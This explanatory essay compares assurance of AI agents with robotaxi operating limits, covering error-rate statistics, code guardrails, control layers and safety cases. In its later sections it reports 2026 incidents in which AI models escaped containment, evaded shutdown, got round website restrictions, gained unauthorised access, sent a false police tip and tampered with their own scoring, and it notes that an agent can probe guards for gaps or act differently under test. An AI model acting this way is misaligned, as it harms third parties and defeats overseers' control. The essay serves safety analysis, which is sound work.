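By the 3/n rule, 100 cases without a serious error put the error rate below 3%, and 500 put it below 0.6%. If the AI then treated 10,000 people, a 0.6% rate would mean 60 serious errors. An AI that makes a serious error once in 200 cases has a 61% chance of getting through the first 100 without one, and an 8% chance of getting through 500.

Even these figures are reliable only if someone notices the errors. In the first stage, physicians correct bad prescriptions before patients receive them, so a lack of injuries is weak evidence that the AI prescribes safely. It is more useful to track how many of its recommendations the physicians had to change, and why. In the later stages, a physician who looks at the same photos as the AI may misjudge a rash in the same way, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient fails to improve. Nolla's weekly check-ins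 with patients should help catch such mistakes.

The company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to its medical adviser in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. If none of 10,000 contained a serious error, the rate would be below 0.03%, which is much stronger evidence than the live stages can provide, as long as the cases resemble Utah's patients. But Nolla's published figure is for how often clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations, which was more than 96%. At 96%, 10,000 cases would include 400 disagreements. Many could be harmless differences over which of two suitable creams to try first, but the percentage doesn't distinguish these from dangerous mistakes.

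How a pilot counts its cases also matters. Doctronic was originally allowed to advance after 250 renewals in total, so a group of drugs with only five reviewed renewals could have advanced with the rest. Even if all five were free of errors, an error rate as high as 45% would still be plausible. Utah now requires 250 renewals in each group, which lowers that limit to 1.2% if none contains an error, and it has removed two drugs from the list. About three months after Doctronic's launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. The state had received no reports of serious incidents, although outside testers who tried to trick the system had found weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

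### Time to correct a mistake

Suppose Nolla's AI makes a certain error once in 200 prescriptions, and physicians review a random tenth of the prescriptions once a week. On average, the first error in the sample will be the tenth one the AI makes. With 20 patients a day, this takes about 100 days. With 1,000 patients a day, it takes about two days, but the physicians may not see the error until the end of the week, when about 35 patients will have received a wrong prescription. A larger service collects evidence faster, but it also does more harm before physicians can act on that evidence.

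The company could review the sample daily or cap the number of new patients, as Waymo can cap the miles driven with new software. Both would work for acne because a cream takes much longer than a day to do harm. At Knight, a daily review would have been useless. Even an engineer who found the fault in five minutes would have been too late, because by then the firm would have been on course to lose about $50 million. Only a limit that blocked orders without waiting for a person could have kept the loss small. Such a limit was possible because a trading program's exposure is a sum of money, which a computer can calculate before each order. The Utah pilot's list of permitted drugs gives it a similar advantage. A general-purpose agent can act as fast as Knight's program, but for much of the harm it could do, there is no number or list to check.

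## Operating limits for software agents

A company can list the tools a software agent may use, even if it cannot list every harm the agent might do. For example, the invoice agent mentioned earlier, which files invoices from 40 known suppliers, could be allowed only to read one mailbox, write to one folder and propose payments. Engineers could first run it in a sandbox with copies of real invoices. The operator could also log every tool call, keep a way to halt the agent, give it the same invoices many times, and release it to one office before the others.

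| Vehicle method | Counterpart for an agent | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | List of permitted tasks and tools | Block any tool or input that is not on the list | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Geofence | Isolated environment, network rules | Block connections to other computers | Harm inside the boundary; gaps in the boundary |
| Telemetry | Log of tool calls | Show afterwards what the agent did | Effects on computers the operator doesn't control |
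| Fallback | Halt order | Prevent further actions | Programs already running, e-mails already sent |
| Repeated tests | Repeated evaluations | Estimate how often a known failure occurs | Untested tasks; behaviour that changes under test |
| Phased release | Staged release | Limit how many people a new fault affects | Faults too rare or too slow to appear early |

Software can enforce a list of permitted tools much better than a list of permitted tasks. A program can check that an invoice agent wrote only to the invoice folder, but not that it filed the right invoice there. Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent that is allowed to read price lists and to e-mail only suppliers could send one supplier's price list to a competing supplier without breaking either rule.

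Network rules work like a geofence because they check an address against a list. They don't limit what the agent does at that address. An agent allowed to open a bank's website to read the balance may also be able to make a transfer, unless the bank offers a read-only login.

### Khlaaf's ODD for AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI in general. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security company Trail of Bits and posted it as a preprint in 2026. It has five categories:

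- Application: the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- Users and agents: everyone involved, including people who label the training data and people whose data it contains.
- Vector: the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or the interface.
- Protected characteristics: race, age, disability and others.
- Assets: what the organisation could lose or damage, such as data, money or equipment.

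An assessor picks one application and checks the other categories for hazards. In Khlaaf's main example, the application is health and the system is a classifier that looks for skin cancer in photos. The hazard is that the training data contain too few pictures of darker skin. When someone uses the classifier on such skin, it will likely miss a cancer or label it benign. The sample entry lists the hazard's severity as critical and its frequency as probable. The developer then adds a safeguard, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until the remaining risk is acceptable.

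A robotaxi's ODD lists limits that a monitor can check during the trip, whereas the categories in Khlaaf's ODD help people find hazards before release. They would not stop the classifier from judging a photo of dark skin. To turn that hazard into an operating limit, the developer would need software that recognises skin tone and refuses some patients. Recognising skin tone raises the same difficulty as recognising roadworks. Refusing those patients is also unfair, so it would be better to collect more pictures of dark skin.

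Khlaaf's central claim is that nobody can assess the risk of a general model without a stated use, because it has too many possible applications to assess. The severity and probability of harm both depend on the use. Misreading one number in 200 hardly matters when a model summarizes restaurant reviews, but it could kill someone if the number is a drug dose. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles.

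Even when the use is stated, the assessment takes a lot of work. Khlaaf lists eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which make 1,064 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers the vector. The paper also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard. Car developers can eventually estimate it from road mileage.

### Rules that an airline agent cannot break

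For some agents, a developer can write the limits directly into code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls this a symbolic guardrail, which is ordinary program code that checks an action against an explicit rule and blocks the action if it breaks the rule. The usual alternative, a second AI model that judges the first one's actions, makes violations rarer but cannot rule them out.

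The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules and relied on it to behave sensibly. Another 19 set only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven had rules precise enough to check. In five of those seven, the rules applied to all of the agent's tasks. All five were for domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had checkable rules that applied to all tasks.

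Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for three domain-specific agents and found that code could enforce 74% of them: 42 of 51 for an airline booking agent, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Nearly all of the enforceable rules needed only a simple check. For instance, before the airline agent cancels a ticket, the program can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not departed. The medical figure is the least certain because that agent's benchmark had no safety rules, so the researchers used language models to write some.

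Finally, they ran the agents twice, once with the rules only in the agent's instructions and once with the code as well.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Broke an enforceable rule, without the code | Completed the task, without the code | Completed the task, with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
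| Medical records, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

In a further 50 tasks, simulated users tried to talk the medical agent into breaking a rule, and without the code they succeeded in 62% of them. With the code, no agent broke an enforceable rule, because the code rejects every action that would break one. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the code as without it. The airline agent's improvement could be due to chance, but the other two agents' improvements are too large for that. The researchers suggest that the agents improved because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem and tries something else, instead of finishing with the wrong result. Both models are now old, and newer ones probably break fewer rules, but the code works the same way with any model.

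Code could not enforce the remaining quarter of the rules. Some concerned tone or making things up. Others required judgement, such as a rule that the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that a developer could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code could enforce that, but a customer who wrote "I want my money back" would not be offered any.

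A check can also give the wrong result if the information it uses is wrong. In the airline test, the agent supplied the customer's ID for the ownership check. If a caller convinces the agent that he is somebody else, the agent may supply that person's ID, and the check will pass. The airline could avoid this by taking the ID from the customer's login.

Such rules are much harder to write for a general-purpose agent. The airline's developers can put a check inside the cancellation tool because their agent has no other way to cancel a ticket. An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can cancel a ticket through any airline's website, using clicks that look like any other clicks.

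### Simple guards around AI components

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make a more general case for such guards. When a failure could be very harmful, engineers have traditionally relied on tests and on a thorough understanding of how each critical component works. They don't have that understanding of a trained model, so Bloomfield and Rushby want to trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers do understand.

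They argue that testing alone is not enough. Under the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3 million runs without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in a million runs. With five-minute runs on 500 computers in parallel, this takes about three weeks. Traditional critical systems often have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and showing that at the same rate of testing would take about 57 years.

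A guard makes it much easier to show that forbidden actions are rare. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 100 runs, and the guard lets through one in 10,000 of those attempts. If the guard's failures are unrelated to the agent's, a forbidden payment goes out once in a million runs. A tester could establish the two rates separately with about 300 runs of the agent and 30,000 tests of the guard.

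But the two may well be related. An agent that tries another way whenever something blocks it is in effect searching for gaps in the guard. If one in 10,000 routes is open and the agent can try 1,000 different routes an hour, it will find the open one within ten hours. Persistence probably helped Hong and colleagues' agents complete more tasks, but it is dangerous here. Self-driving cars have less of this problem because they don't test the barriers one by one when they meet a closed road.

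Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that some guards need AI, for example to detect the vehicles a car must keep away from. They propose several layers of different guards, with conventional software as the last one. Where some failures are tolerable, the operator can plan to recover from them, but a recovery plan doesn't help if the harm is irreversible.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), gives another reason for using several guards: the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. Before the robot starts, software can check whether the plan respects the residents' rest periods. It can't find out until the day of the visits that one room is off limits because of a medical procedure, and it can check the robot's speed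 only while the robot is moving.

The ODD that Bensalem and colleagues propose for agents covers physical conditions, who authorised the task and what privacy rules apply. It also sets which tools the agent may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint, and the operator can shorten that time when conditions get worse. If each of the three layers holds with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. That still allows up to a 3% chance that at least one layer fails, far more than one in a million. Bensalem and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to estimate the individual probabilities well when an agent's surroundings keep changing.

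### The failed shutdown of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the network rules and contacted an outside service. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

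OpenAI had introduced new monitoring and halt procedures a month earlier, after its models broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that an alert had to go out within 30 minutes, and that staff had to pause the run if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30. In September the alert went out on time, so the monitoring worked, but the network rules and the shutdown failed.

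OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out new rules in November. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and the strongest ones continually test the containment for gaps. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. These stages resemble a robotaxi company's progress from specialists to employees to paying passengers.

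The 35 seconds start with the order, so a person or a system has to notice the problem first. If the alert and the response took as long as they did in September, the agent would have up to 18 minutes to keep acting before the order.

Anthropic's case was different because its agents were mostly on websites they could reach legitimately. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

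A network rule could not have prevented much of this, since Anthropic had given the agents access to the live web. The restrictions were on other people's websites, and the company relied on the model to respect them. Incidents were not always noticed quickly, either. In July one of the company's models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police, who had filed the tip as spam, called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

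The company had found a more serious problem over the summer. In several of an outside partner's security tests, Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the partner had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. A monitor now blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers are supposed to check the isolation before each evaluation and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it can't.

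### Four incidents, but out of how many?

Anthropic had complete records of these tests, but it still had to search them for incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents. In August, staff found transcripts that the search had missed and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. They then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

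Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no internet connection and could not have done the same thing. Waymo's crash rate avoids much of this problem because a car can crash in any mile it drives. Agents have no comparable unit. A rate per hour would mix hours spent reading documents with hours spent paying bills, which carry very different risks.

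### The same task eight times

An agent can do the same task differently each time, because a language model's output is partly random and the websites the agent uses change. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a success rate of 98.7% per attempt.

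The average doesn't measure an agent's consistency. If another agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, its average is also 90%, but it has a 90% chance of completing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. This agent is much easier to contain, because engineers can find the tasks it fails at and remove them from its permitted uses. They can tell the two agents apart only by running each task several times.

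Repeated runs matter even more for harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise to solve. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does as standard, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity.

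Nine in 43 is 21%. If that is the true rate, a tester who ran the exercise three times would have about an even chance of never seeing the behaviour, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The rate is also specific to the exercise and its conditions, much as four collisions in 20 runs of one traffic scenario are weak evidence of a car's crash rate on the road.

The best-known measure of agents' abilities uses a much lower standard of reliability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software,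 and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour.

As a rough estimate, if an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, one that completes half of all tasks that take a person 27 hours would complete 99% of 23-minute tasks and 99.9% of tasks a little over two minutes long. To reach 99.9% on 27-hour tasks, its time horizon would have to grow almost 700-fold, which would take 34 months at the current pace. By contrast, Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about one per 100,000 hours of driving at an average of 15 mph.

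However, the two figures measure different things. An agent that fails to finish a program usually harms nobody, while a crash always does some damage. An agent can also do harm while succeeding at its task, as Claude could have done by solving the security exercise through somebody else's computer. So a longer time horizon doesn't establish that an agent is safer. The agent may make fewer mistakes, but it may also be better at getting around restrictions. A figure comparable to a crash rate would count unauthorised actions in ordinary use, separately for each kind of task.

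### Evidence about the use or about the model

Khlaaf thinks AI should be deployed for stated, narrow purposes, as do Hong and colleagues. An airline that does this can list its agent's tools, enforce most of its rules in code and count failures per thousand bookings. It can also change the model without rewriting the rules, although it would have to repeat the tests. Hong and colleagues consider general-purpose agents still too risky for companies that can't tolerate a serious incident, even if the agents usually follow common sense.

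Khlaaf adds that a system can do what its developers intended and still be unsafe. A driverless car that has to change lanes before a turn can do so exactly as designed but force another driver to brake hard. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate safety requirement, for instance that the manoeuvre must not make anyone brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². Evidence that a model is aligned with its developers' goals would not remove the need for this requirement, because the danger comes from the particular manoeuvre.

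The incidents of 2026 are the best argument for the other position, that we need evidence about the model itself because its capabilities are general. Several happened in training or evaluation, before anyone had deployed the model for a stated use. The models also got past limits that would have stopped a less capable program. Anthropic writes that containment and monitoring are critical but don't explain why a model took a dangerous action. If a model tends to work around restrictions, it may do so when assisting an accountant as well as in a security exercise, so assessing each use separately could miss the common cause.

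Anthropic has some evidence of such a cause. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where the model could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This suggests that developers can learn something about a model's behaviour across many tasks from how they trained it. But the evidence comes only from simulations, in which another AI model generated the results of every action.

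A safety case can combine evidence of both kinds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each advance in capability makes models complex in new ways.

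For a training run, the top claim might be that the model will not cause serious harm outside the company. It could rest on four subclaims: the environment is closed, the monitor detects an escape within 15 minutes, a halt order works, and the model does not look for ways out. The September incident would have disproved the first, the third and probably the fourth. Engineers can check the first three with planned escape attempts and shutdown drills, much as a robotaxi company can practise withdrawing its fleet. A clean test result is weak evidence for the fourth if the model can tell that it is being tested.

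The more an agent can access, the more its safety depends on the fourth subclaim. The invoice agent's operator can cap payments and hold them for approval, so the company's losses stay small even if the model behaves badly. An agent with a browser, a command line and the user's passwords has far more ways to do harm, and guards cover a smaller share of them. McDermid and colleagues' proposal for modular safety cases would let the operator reuse the developer's evidence about the model, but someone still has to produce that evidence.

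Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to their incidents partly by cutting off live internet access, much as Waymo took its cars off freeways. This works for training and many evaluations, but it can't last for products that people buy to book travel, search the web and answer e-mail.
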